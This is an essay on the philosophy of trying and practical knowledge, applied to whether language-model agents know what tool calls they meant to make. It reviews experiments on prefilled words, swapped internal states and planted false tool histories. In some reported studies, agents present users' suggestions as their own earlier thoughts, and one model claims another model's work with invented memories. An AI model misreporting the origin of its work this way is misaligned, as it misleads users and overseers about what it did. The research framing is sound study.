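Ruben takes two of James's cases as examples of trying without acting. But the muscles in a restrained limb may still be working hard. Ludwig points out that a person with an anaesthetised arm may be pushing against a restraint without knowing it, and pushing is an action. His better example of trying without acting is a man who has unknowingly received a drug that stops nerve impulses from reaching his muscles. The man decides to raise his arm, but no muscle contracts. It still seems natural to say that he tried.

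Ruben's other objection to identifying trying with physical action, which does not depend on paralysis, is that one attempt can involve several actions. For example, someone might try to stop a flood by starting a pump, lowering a barrier and closing a sluice, all of which are necessary. He makes one attempt but performs three actions. The attempt cannot be identical to each of the three, because then they would be identical to one another, and there is no reason to identify it with one rather than another.

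None of this proves that trying is an act of will. Ruben does not believe that it is, and Ludwig denies that there are such acts. On Ludwig's account, "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door", where "did something" stands in for a more specific verb, such as "pushed" or "turned the key". English grammar gives him some support, since it allows "his openings of the door" but not "his tryings to open the door". For the man with the paralysed arm, the verb describes only how his intention began to take effect, which he did only in the loose sense in which people "do" things like snoring. McDowell (2011) also resists the picture of an inner act with a movement attached, and proposes that when someone intentionally moves her body, the intention is an aspect of something entirely bodily.

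### How people know that they have moved

James thought Landry's patient was so sure because of habit. All our lives, the will to move has been followed by the sensation of moving, except when we felt something resist. When we feel no resistance, the idea of the movement comes to mind so strongly that we mistake it for the movement itself. He describes a test that anyone can try. The person lays a palm on a table with the forefinger over the edge, bends that finger back as far as it will go, and then tries to bend its last joint without looking. The joint seems to bend, although it does not.

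Later experiments suggest that healthy people also rely on what they intend and expect. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) asked volunteers to draw straight lines on a tablet while a mirror hid the drawing hand and showed them only the line. A computer turned the visible line to one side. The volunteers moved their hands the other way to keep the line looking straight, but they were largely unaware of this and tended to report that the hand had gone where the line went. *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* describes a recent variant in which people steer a cursor with one hand or by leaning the whole body, and a computer turns the cursor's path by between 7.5 and 30 degrees in 75% of the trials.

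Experimenters can also change what people expect. *Sensorimotor Recalibration Depends on Attribution of Sensory Prediction Errors to Internal Causes* reports that false visual feedback altered the direction in which people later perceived themselves to be pointing. The researchers infer that the feedback had changed the brain's predictions of what a movement would feel and look like. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* found that after training with unreliable feedback, people noticed only larger errors, although they reached about as accurately as they did without the training. So a person's awareness of a movement can get worse while her control of it stays the same.

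People do not always misjudge what they did. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* cites two earlier studies of a virtual skittles game in which players had an accurate idea of how they had moved and where the ball went.

Some evidence comes from stroke patients who insist that they can move a paralysed arm. Berti and colleagues (2005) compared these patients with paralysed patients who acknowledged their condition, and found that denial was associated with damage to brain areas that also help to plan and control movement. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) placed a realistic rubber hand where the patient's own hand would be. They asked the patient to raise the hand, said that someone else would raise it, or told the patient to expect no movement. Patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved when they had meant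 to move it themselves than in the other two conditions.

A common explanation is that the brain predicts the sensory effects of a movement and compares the prediction with the actual sensory feedback. If the comparison fails, a person can mistake the prediction for the movement. But an intention to move does not always produce this illusion. James cites the physician Charlton Bastian, who wrote that a man who wills his paralysed legs to move will report only a sense of "utter powerlessness".

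These findings do not apply directly to language models. The explanation depends on a moving body, continuous sensation, and a mechanism that compares the two, and a model that emits a tool call has no such body. The model also does not have to estimate what it has written, as a person has to estimate where her unseen hand is, because the harness normally puts the call itself into the context.

Training text may contain many tool calls followed by sentences such as "I've sent the email", so a model might write such a sentence out of something like James's habit, regardless of what happened to the call. This resemblance deserves its own test on models, because experiments on stroke patients cannot show whether models do this.

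### Retreating to what one tries to do

If people can be wrong about whether their own arms have moved, what they know without observation may be limited to something harder to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several versions of this view. Perhaps agents need to know only what they intend (Noel Fleming), what they are trying to do (John Searle), or which basic actions they are performing (Kieran Setiya). Davidson required only that an agent know what she is doing under at least one description that makes it intentional, so the man making carbon copies in his example might know only that he is moving his hand.

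Holguín and Lederman's account would combine two of these versions. They hold that, side effects aside, if a person does something intentionally, she does it by trying to do it. Since nobody does a basic action by doing something else, doing it and trying to do it must be the same. This appears to start a regress, because she would then have to try by trying to try. They stop it by arguing that trying to try to do something is just trying to do it. On this view, an agent's basic action would be trying to call a tool. The call itself would not be basic, because the agent can try to make it while the harness is off.

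People do retreat in everyday life from saying what they were doing to saying what they were trying to do. Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, quotes an example from Kevin Falvey. I put the kettle on the stove and say, "I'm making tea." If someone tells me that the stove is broken, I should no longer say that I was making tea, only that I was trying to. But if the stove works and a phone call interrupts me, I can still say that I was making tea when the phone rang. So "I'm making tea" can be true even if I never finish, but not if making tea was impossible from the start.

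The objection to making the retreat general is that it gives up what was interesting about knowledge of action. People unsurprisingly know their own intentions without looking. Anscombe's bolder idea was that a person can know in a similar way that something is happening in the world, such as a window opening, because she is the one opening it. She summed this up as "I do what happens". If I know in this way only that I am trying to open the window, I have to find out whether it is opening as any bystander would.

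Schwenkler also discusses an example of Anscombe's in which retreating to a claim about bodily movement seems to lead away from what the person knows best. A physiologist asks her to keep a moving device level by working a handle. With practice she learns to do it, and can say much more exactly what she is doing to the device than what her arm is doing. She doesn't work out what she is doing to the device from some safer knowledge of her arm's movement. An agent may know what it is doing with an email in a similar way, since it could state the new delivery date and the recipients far more readily than the number of tokens in the call.

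When the task is difficult, as Schwenkler says, Anscombe has to look at the device to know that it is level. The agent cannot watch the mail server in the same way while the email is on its way. It therefore has a stronger case than she does for saying only that it is trying, although a user who asks whether the client knows about the new date learns little from "I'm trying to tell them".

### What trying could be in a language model

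It would be more accurate to say that the agent tries *by* emitting calls than that its trying is the emission of a call. The strict identity is the simplest answer, since the call is in the log and exists before the mail tool does anything. But Ruben's flood raises a difficulty for it. If the agent tries to reach the client by emailing, posting in a shared channel and changing the calendar entry, it makes one attempt with three calls.

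Alternatively, the trying may be a state of the model that comes before the call. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how such a state forms. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose to move left, right, up or down. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, forced a choice and recorded the probability of each move.

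Across 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the model's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model stated its choice. In 99.87% of these, the preferred move had settled before that statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

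Something in the model therefore predicts what it will do well before it acts, but it is less clear that this is trying. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the method measures what the model would do if someone stopped it and demanded an answer. A person who has decided to phone Jones is not yet trying to reach him. Ludwig similarly distinguishes preparing from attempting, since someone who buys a can of paint is not yet trying to paint the house. The settled preference looks more like a decision, and the attempt begins when the model starts to output the call.

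There may also be no particular thing in the model that is the trying. If Ludwig is right, "the agent tried to send an email" means only that it did something with the intention of sending one. Emitting the output is plainly something the agent did, so the remaining question is whether it did so with that intention.

### Do such agents have intentions?

The case for ascribing intentions often starts from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of Lee Se-dol, the Go champion who played the program AlphaGo. Lee could not predict its moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do. The same method works for the supplier's agent. If its email to the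 client bounces, someone who knows its task can predict that it will look for another address. Philosophers who think that having intentions is just being reliably predictable in this way will say that the agent has them.

Bridewell is wary of applying words like "intention" loosely to software, because people then expect more from it than it can do. He proposes asking whether a system performs the functions that intentions perform in people. In human planning, an intention stores the result of deliberation, commits the person to it, and helps them fit other plans around it. People also expect someone who acts intentionally to have the necessary skill, know which of their intentions they are carrying out, monitor their progress, and find another way if the first is blocked.

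When an agent writes a plan into its context and follows it over dozens of calls, the plan preserves an earlier choice and shapes later ones. But if the harness shortens the context and leaves the plan out, the agent may lose the commitment without having reconsidered it.

It is harder for an agent to know which intention it is carrying out. Bridewell imagines Amelia, who means to give her old coat to charity but cannot find it. Her mother has already put it in the box Amelia is giving away, so Amelia donates the coat without knowing it. An agent could be in the same position if it meant to tell a colleague a date, failed to find her address, and sent the email anyway through a mail program that copies her in on everything. The colleague would learn the date, as the agent intended, but the agent would not know it was telling her.

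Okcu and colleagues provide evidence both for and against the model's control over its moves. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. But reasoning made its moves fit better with what it represented. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its choices to estimate how much it "valued" each position. They then calculated how much less value each move had than the best move given those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. A larger model would probably walk into fewer walls, but the failures show that a model, like a person, can have the relevant information without acting on it.

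The same researchers also moved reasoning from one decision into another. The model's forced choices then followed the transplanted reasoning, while direct edits to its internal activity had limited influence. This supports the view that the model has intentions, because it suggests that the written reasoning steers the action, as an intention should. But it also means that anyone who can write in the model's context can supply the intention. We would hesitate to say that a man had intentions of his own if he did whatever was written in his diary, no matter who wrote it.

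Another objection is that a model only continues text as a character with intentions would, so the intentions belong to a fictional character. This may be a good reason not to attribute human feelings about the client to the model, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the agent's output has an aim, because the plan leads to real tool calls and the agent may change its approach when a call fails.

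The functional case for intentions is therefore fairly good when an agent keeps to a plan, works around obstacles and can report what it is doing. It is much weaker when a model makes a single call in reply to a one-line instruction, because the aim may come almost entirely from the instruction. In either case, "I'm trying to send the email" can be a fair report in the functional sense of "trying".

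### Calls that never run and calls that run without effect

"I tried to send it" can describe two different failures. In one, the agent emits a call but no software runs it, perhaps because the harness crashed, the user refused permission, or a missing brace made the call unreadable. In the other, the mail tool runs but no email goes out, for instance because the server drops the message.

If the call never ran, the agent tried to use the mail tool but failed, like Ludwig's drugged man, whose nerve impulses never reached his muscles. If the call ran without effect, the agent used the mail tool but failed to send an email, like someone whose muscles pull against a restraint. A simple example of the second case occurs in the grid world when the model chooses to move into a wall, and the environment processes the move but leaves the model on the same square.

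Someone repairing the system needs to know which failure occurred, because the fault is in a different place in each case. The difference also matters for safety, because the competitor cannot have received the message from a call that never ran, but a tool that ran and failed to reach the client may still have delivered it to some of the people on copy.

When a model calls a tool that does not exist, such as a fax tool that nobody has installed, it is unclear whether it tried to send a fax. Ludwig notes that it sounds wrong to say "Jack tried to start a car, but there was no car to start", although people can certainly try to find the Fountain of Youth. He leaves open whether trying needs some real connection to its object. Holguín and Lederman hold that someone can try to lift a rock with her mind by staring at it and scrunching up her face. On their view the model could have tried to send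 a fax, whereas on a stricter view it only thought that it was trying.

Falvey's tea example helps with what the agent may say afterwards. If the mail server was down the whole time, "I was sending the email" is false, and the agent should say that it was trying to. If the server was working but the connection broke halfway through, the agent was sending the email when it broke. But when the model emits the last token of its call, its context can be exactly the same whether the server is up, down or about to fail.

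## Testing whether a model knows what it meant to emit

After a model emits a call to an email tool, the harness adds the text of that call to the model's context. If a user then asks, "Did you mean to copy in ten people?", the model can find ten addresses in the "cc" field and answer yes. An engineer could give the same answer by reading the same text in the log, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model knows what it did in a way that an onlooker does not.

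This difficulty hardly arises for people. When a lecturer explains what she meant to say in the sentence she just spoke, nobody suspects her of reading it off a transcript, because she doesn't have one. A model normally has a transcript of its output, and that transcript can also be false, because whoever controls the harness can prefill a call in the model's turn or alter a call the model made.

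### Three routes to "I meant that call"

An agent could *reread* the call and accept it as its own because it appears in the model's turn. It could *recompute* the call from the request and the correspondence, then compare the result with the call on record. Or it could *consult* the state that produced the call, if some trace of that state remains.

As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them when it processes later tokens. The results stored just before a tool call can carry information about what the model was going to write. They don't depend on who then writes the call, so a model could notice a substitution by comparing them with the call.

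Suppose the agent was about to give its email the subject "New delivery date", but a faulty harness wrote "Updated delivery date" into its turn instead. An agent that rereads its turn will say it meant "Updated delivery date". Recomputing won't help much, since either wording would suit the email. Consulting could reveal the switch, provided the model had settled on its own wording before the subject line began.

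Only consulting the state behind a call resembles knowledge without observation, because the agent relies on what guided the call. Rereading is a form of observation, and recomputing is inference, much like that of someone who can't remember locking the door but concludes that she did because she always does. Consulting a stored state need not count as observation directed inward. A lecturer's knowledge of what she is writing must also depend on something in her that guides her hand, and we don't conclude from this that she observes it.

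### Privileged access

Philosophers say that people have *privileged access* to their own mental states, meaning a way of knowing them that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can report without watching her own behavior.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues looked for something similar in language models. They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that the first model drew on something the records did not contain. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model could make such predictions by silently working out the answer it would give and then describing it, which requires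 no representation of its own states.

In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of introspection. As Singh and colleagues report it, a model introspects only if its self-report is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Song and colleagues tested whether models could report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Across the range of actual temperatures, models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a different model given the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as well.

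By this standard, an agent that reports which addresses were in its email tool call is not introspecting, because a text search of the log takes less computation and is at least as reliable. A better test would use a case in which someone reading the log could not tell what the model meant, or would get it wrong.

### A random word in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created such a case with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

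This answer alone does not show how a model knows. "Bread" is an odd reply to a sentence about something else, and any reader could guess that something had gone wrong. To find out what the answer depended on, Lindsey intervened on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey had recorded the pattern of activations that goes with each word, and could add that pattern while the model processed other text. Across 50 random pairs of sentence and prefilled word, the experiment compared three conditions:

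- Lindsey added nothing.
- Lindsey added the pattern for the prefilled word while the model processed the sentence.
- Lindsey added the pattern for some other random word at the same place.

Another Claude model judged how often the model disowned the word. Adding the matching pattern made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word less often and claim it as intended more often. The pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so a disturbance in the model's activity cannot by itself explain the result. Adding the matching pattern after the prefill, on the question about whether the model had meant the word, had no similar effect either.

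The visible text was the same in all these conditions, so a model that only reread it would have given the same verdict each time. Because the verdict changed, it must depend partly on states that the model computed before the word appeared. Recomputing is harder to rule out altogether. Lindsey describes recomputing from the raw text and consulting a finished intention as two ends of a spectrum, because a model can also draw on partly processed representations of the sentence. If the added pattern has made the model represent the sentence as being about bread, the model may arrive at "bread" when it recomputes what word it would say.

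When a model claimed the planted word, it also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. In one example the explanation was plausible and confidently stated. In the "bread" example, the model began to explain, recognised that the explanation was bizarre, and withdrew it. So an agent that says "I meant that" could be reporting a real internal state but inventing the reason for it. If the supplier's agent said it copied in the tenth man because he handles the account, the user would need to check that reason separately.

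The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, though many others showed it to some degree. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and depend on context. The experiment also shows that consulting can go wrong, since the models claimed as their own words that someone else had written.

### Confidence on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of self-recognition that do not depend on asking the model anything. They measured the entropy of its output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. If the model gives probability *p(v)* to each token *v* in its vocabulary, the entropy is

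H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is about 0.69 nats when a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two tokens, and zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Chat replies might be easier to predict than web pages, so the researchers had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then had every model process every answer. Each model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Overall, the researchers report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text. The entropy gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It was also absent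 in the version of Llama that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Part of the explanation lies in surprise. The surprise of a token, S, is −log p for the probability the model had given it, and for text that the model samples itself, the average surprise equals the entropy. The researchers added one token at a time to a text and found that the entropy changed from H to a new value H′ roughly according to

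(H′ − H) / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β.

So a token more surprising than expected makes the model less certain of what follows. The sensitivity *a* was similar in all the settings tested. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing the model's activations towards the patterns that go with high surprise raised its entropy.

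This is recognition only in a weak sense, much as people climb a familiar staircase more surely than a strange one without being able to say how high the steps are. The signal may also be uneven across a tool call, because braces and field names are almost fully predictable whoever writes the call. A difference would be more likely to appear in the subject line and body of the email.

### Settled topics and swapped states

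To consult an intention, a model must have formed one before it produced the output. G. and Lindsey found evidence of such intentions. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended prompts, including "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every prompt, the trained assistant model concentrated on fewer topics than the original text predictor did, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before its first token. When the researchers began its answer with a different topic, such as "Haggis is", its entropy over the rest of the answer went up.

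Recomputing an earlier choice is also easier on topics where the model's answers rarely vary. If a model nearly always picks the same food, it can work out its earlier choice from scratch, and so can an outsider who has seen its other answers.

To find out what the model uses to answer direct questions about prefilling, the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then report whether somebody had prefilled the start of its answer. Without changing the text, they replaced the keys and values stored for the user's question with those from another question. In one version, the model had freely chosen a food, and the researchers swapped in the keys and values from a request to describe haggis. The model then reported its own answer as a prefill. The researchers could produce this false report in all eight subject areas, although the timing of the swap mattered in some.

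The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. In five areas the model reliably noticed a real prefill, assigning a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the verdict "prefilled". After they swapped in stored values that matched the prefilled topic, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict.

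The researchers interpret this as the model comparing a stored intention with the written answer. That may be right, but the values they swapped in came from a question that names haggis, so those values may carry the question's content as well as any plan for answering it. A model that recomputed its answer from the altered record of the question would reach the same verdict. Lindsey's word experiment is less open to this doubt because it left the question in place and added only a pattern for one word.

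The swap also showed that a model's stated verdict and its confidence on its own text rely on different mechanisms. The researchers split the effect of the swap into the part along the directions that track surprise and entropy, and the remainder. The part along those directions did not change the verdict on its own, while the remainder alone reproduced the whole effect. An engineer who sees low entropy on a mail call therefore cannot conclude that the agent can say whether it wrote the call.

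*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model registers and what it reports. While 19 open-weight models answered simple questions, a program replaced every "the" in their output with an unrelated word such as "canoe". In all 19, the tokens that followed became more surprising on average, yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned a substitution. After one swap, a model apologised for having written "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write something else. The rise in surprise is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since an out-of-place "canoe" would have the same effect in anyone's text. The apology is more informative, because the model took responsibility for a word it had not chosen.

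G. and Lindsey caution that they used simple prompts and did not test agents. They do not know how recognition behaves in an agent's context, where the model's own text alternates with large amounts of text from tools, files and documents. The supplier's mail call might be a few dozen tokens among thousands that other people and programs wrote.

### Self-knowledge or a sense that something is odd?

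Singh and colleagues argue that evidence for introspection must meet two conditions. The first is *privileged access*, meaning that the model could not have found the answer in its input. The second is *second-order computation*, meaning that the report comes from a representation of the model's state as the model's own. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, but saying that the strip represents the temperature to the thermostat would add little. Similarly, a feature in a model might trigger the sentence "my activations were altered" without representing any alteration.

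Singh and colleagues mainly criticize another of Lindsey's experiments, in which the model is told that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activity and is asked whether it detects one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms. They object that in this design "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials.

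They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, which uses a prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept but leaves its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between "injected" and "nothing", but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added a third option, for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The reports seem to track something unusual rather than interventions on activations in particular.

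Other work on injected concepts fits this reading. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites evidence from Lederman and Mahowald that models can detect an anomaly but often make up what the injected concept was. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduces the detection of injections in an open Qwen model but does not settle whether its signal would differ between an injection and a matching change to the input.

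The gaslight result does not carry over directly to the prefill experiments, which Singh and colleagues did not test. Lindsey's unrelated-word condition also already shows that a general disturbance is not enough to make a model claim "bread". But a researcher could apply the idea behind the control by putting a paragraph about bakeries in the prompt before prefilling "bread". If the model then claimed the word as readily as it did after the added pattern, its answer might depend only on how well the word suits the context, which an outsider can also judge.

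The gaslight objection does not apply to the entropy findings because they involve no report, but for the same reason they cannot show that a model knows anything about itself. The swapped-state verdicts do depend on something other than the visible text. They still may not meet the demand for second-order computation, because a model could compare the topic of the question with the topic of the answer without representing either as something it intended.

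Privileged access is the more important condition for judging "I meant that call". Singh and colleagues address the strong claim that models inspect their own hidden states, and they acknowledge that other accounts of self-knowledge require less. Someone who knows that she is writing "therefore" is usually thinking about the word, not about her intention to write it. It would be enough for the agent's verdict to depend on the state behind the call and to be more reliable than an outside reader's. The evidence that models can meet this condition is still partial. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

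### Claiming and disowning work in long records

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models in conditions closer to those of a working agent. They had six models work on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, which produced long records full of tool calls. They then showed each model its own records and other models' records, always in the place where its own turns would be, and asked whether it had written them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model says it wrote its own records and how often it says it didn't write the others, so guessing gives 50%.

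The answers depended heavily on how the researchers put the question:

| Form of the question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 56.9% | 41.0% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| No mention of insertion | 55.0% | 42.2% | 77.3% | 53.7% | 52.7% |
| Told to reason first | 49.2% | 55.0% | 81.3% | 52.2% | 78.0% |
| Prefills explained in detail | 46.2% | 58.2% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 86.3% |

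Some of these scores are well above chance, but they don't show that a model consulted anything, because the records differed in style, length and success as well as authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful records as their own. Gemini once mistook a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its own and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

In another example, an agent had sent an email for its user, and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied having written the messages. It cited tags that the testing software had accidentally left in the text, which anyone reading the same text could have used. The tags did not always help, but on ordinary chats they changed the model's rate of attribution by 24 percentage points.

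A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that style matters more than intention when models judge whether text is their own. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the option that the model consistently rejected. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign in 34%, 35% or 9% of cases, depending on where it was inserted. When the text imitated samples of the model's own replies, these rates fell to 6%, 0% and 0%. It still argued for the rejected option, so a model that consulted a settled preference should have had reason to disown it. In other trials, more explicit instructions raised detection considerably, to 95% for tampered reasoning, so models can detect more than the low rates suggest.

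Agents can also present their users' ideas as their own. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added misleading advice to programming tasks and used a language model to check how agents later described it. Agents presented the advice as their own idea more than twice as often as they did on the same tasks without it. In one task, the user suggested that the fault lay in how a login form cleaned its input. The agent later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". An agent that accepts a suggestion can fairly say "I think", but "initially, I thought" wrongly implies that the idea began with the agent.

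A false history can affect what the agent does next, whether or not anyone asks who wrote it. In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) inserted misleading tool records into customer-service conversations without changing the correct next step. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, then made the wrong decision in 32.1% of the cases it had got right with the original history. When the inserted record used a wrong format, the model copied that format 65.8% of the time. So if someone planted an extra address in one of the supplier's earlier calls, the agent might repeat it in the next email, even if it would have said, if asked, that it didn't write that call.

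### An experiment with substituted calls

A decisive test would mix genuine and substituted tool calls in one long record and ask the agent which calls it meant. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they change the authorship of a whole programming record at once, and their experiments do not identify the mechanism behind the answers. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test.

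The substituted call would have to be one the agent could plausibly have made. A researcher could run the supplier's agent twice from the same point and replace the call from one run with the call from the other. The tools would then carry out the substituted call in a test environment, because a result that did not match the call would reveal the switch. The researcher would also have to account for any written plan, because if the agent has already written "copy in the ten colleagues", an outsider can compare the plan with the call as easily as the agent can.

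The three routes predict different answers:

| Change | Rereading | Recomputing from the text | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call in another model's style | May notice | May notice | May notice |
| An equally plausible call from the same model | Misses it | Misses it | Notices, if the model had settled on its own call |
| The same call, with the states before it altered | Same verdict | Same verdict | Different verdict |

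The outside reader should be a different model of similar ability, given the same record plus samples of the agent's other work so that it can learn the agent's style. A second copy of the agent would be a poor control, because a copy given the same context computes the same internal states.

Researchers have to find the states that precede a call before they can alter them. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a localised pattern of activity behind the decision to call a tool, and reports that it carries over between tools and kinds of request. Researchers could weaken or strengthen this pattern just before a recorded call, leave the text unchanged, and ask whether the agent had meant to call a tool. They would need another method for the contents of the call, because a decision to use the mail tool does not determine who is copied on the message.

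The test should also include a counterpart to the gaslight condition, in which a hint in the text makes the substituted call seem natural. If altering the states changes the agent's verdict but the hint does not, and the agent also does better than the outside reader on the substituted calls, then the agent has some access to what it meant. If the outside reader does just as well, a user who wants to know whether the agent meant to copy in the tenth man can learn as much by giving the log to someone else as by asking the agent.

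## Choosing a standard for knowing what one is doing

An agent that could tell its own calls from substituted ones would know something about its own output. The statement "I'm emailing the team" is also about what a mail program is doing. Suppose the supplier's agent has emitted its call, and the user asks what it is doing while the mail program is still working. The harness lets the model answer at that point, and the model writes, "I'm emailing the team." If the message really is going out, the statement is true, but philosophers disagree about what more it takes to know what one is doing.

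### Anscombe's practical knowledge

Anscombe set the most demanding standard. In *Intention* (1957), she held that people always know without observation what they are intentionally doing, including the effects they are intentionally producing.

She used the question "Why?", asked in the sense that calls for a reason, to pick out the descriptions under which an action is intentional. The man at the pump can say why he is moving his arm (to work the pump) and why he is working the pump (to fill the cistern). If he replied that he wasn't aware of filling the cistern, he would not be filling it intentionally.

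The question can also reveal the answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, asking someone why she is doing something tells her that she is doing it. This matters even more with a language model, because the harness puts the question into the model's context. To find out what the agent already knew, a user should ask "What are you doing?" without mentioning the ten people.

Ordinary knowledge has to fit facts that are already there. Anscombe called it "speculative", and contrasted it with the "practical" knowledge people have of their own intentional actions. In her example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include "butter", but the man has bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in his list, while the man's is in what he bought, and it would be absurd for the man to fix it by changing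 "butter" to "margarine" on his list.

An agent's plan to copy in ten colleagues is like the shopper's list. If the call contains only nine addresses, the call is wrong. The harness's log is like the detective's list. The sentence "I'm emailing the team" could be a plan or a record, and we can tell which by what the agent does when it discovers that it left someone out. It might send her the message, as the shopper would go back for butter, or it might just change its statement to "I'm emailing most of the team".

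Anscombe also described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas was explaining how God knows the world. He compared God to an architect, who knows a house because he designed it, while other people learn about it from the house itself.

Many readers take "cause" here to mean a *formal* cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* (2015) gives the example of Vashti, who is cracking an egg to make a soufflé. Someone making an omelette could make the same movements. Vashti's movements are part of making a soufflé because that is what she understands herself to be doing.

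Schwenkler argues that this is not enough. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that think "now I'll go this way" as the wind blows them about. Their thoughts might always match their movements without affecting where they go. Practical knowledge has to guide the action, so it must concern something in the person's power, and the person must use it to bring that thing about. For example, a shopper who wants butter will put a packet back when he sees that it is margarine.

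The agent's understanding of its task guides it while it writes the call, because that understanding affects which addresses the model includes. After that, the agent's understanding has little influence on what happens until a result comes back.

Anscombe nevertheless thought that someone in almost this position could have practical knowledge of what is done. Her example was a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He can't see the building and receives no reports, so he needs a superhuman imagination to settle everything in the right order.

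Anscombe sometimes wrote as if a person directing builders would know just as well what she was doing if the builders had all gone home. She said that when she wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard, her knowledge would have been the same if the chalk had failed. Schwenkler replies that nobody can know she is doing something that she isn't doing, and finds that Anscombe accepts this elsewhere. Anscombe says that if the pipe has a hole in it, the man at the pump is not replenishing the water supply. So if the mail server is down, a software agent does not know that it is emailing the team.

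Anscombe said little about why the director has knowledge, rather than a lucky guess, when the builders are at work and he is right. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, suggests that practical knowledge involves intention as speculative knowledge involves belief. If so, it may be a mistake to ask what evidence supports the director's belief. But his intention would still need some dependable connection with what the builders do.

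### Two arguments for Anscombe's thesis

One argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from how processes lead to their results. If a house is burning now and has burnt down by evening, that is no accident, and the same is true if someone who is writing a letter has written one by evening. In an intentional action, the connection between process and result depends on the agent's own idea of what she is doing. The letter writer can stop to cook a snack and still be writing the letter, because she thinks of herself as writing it and will go back to it. She therefore represents herself as writing a letter, and it is no accident that she is right, which seems nearly enough to say that she knows she is writing one.

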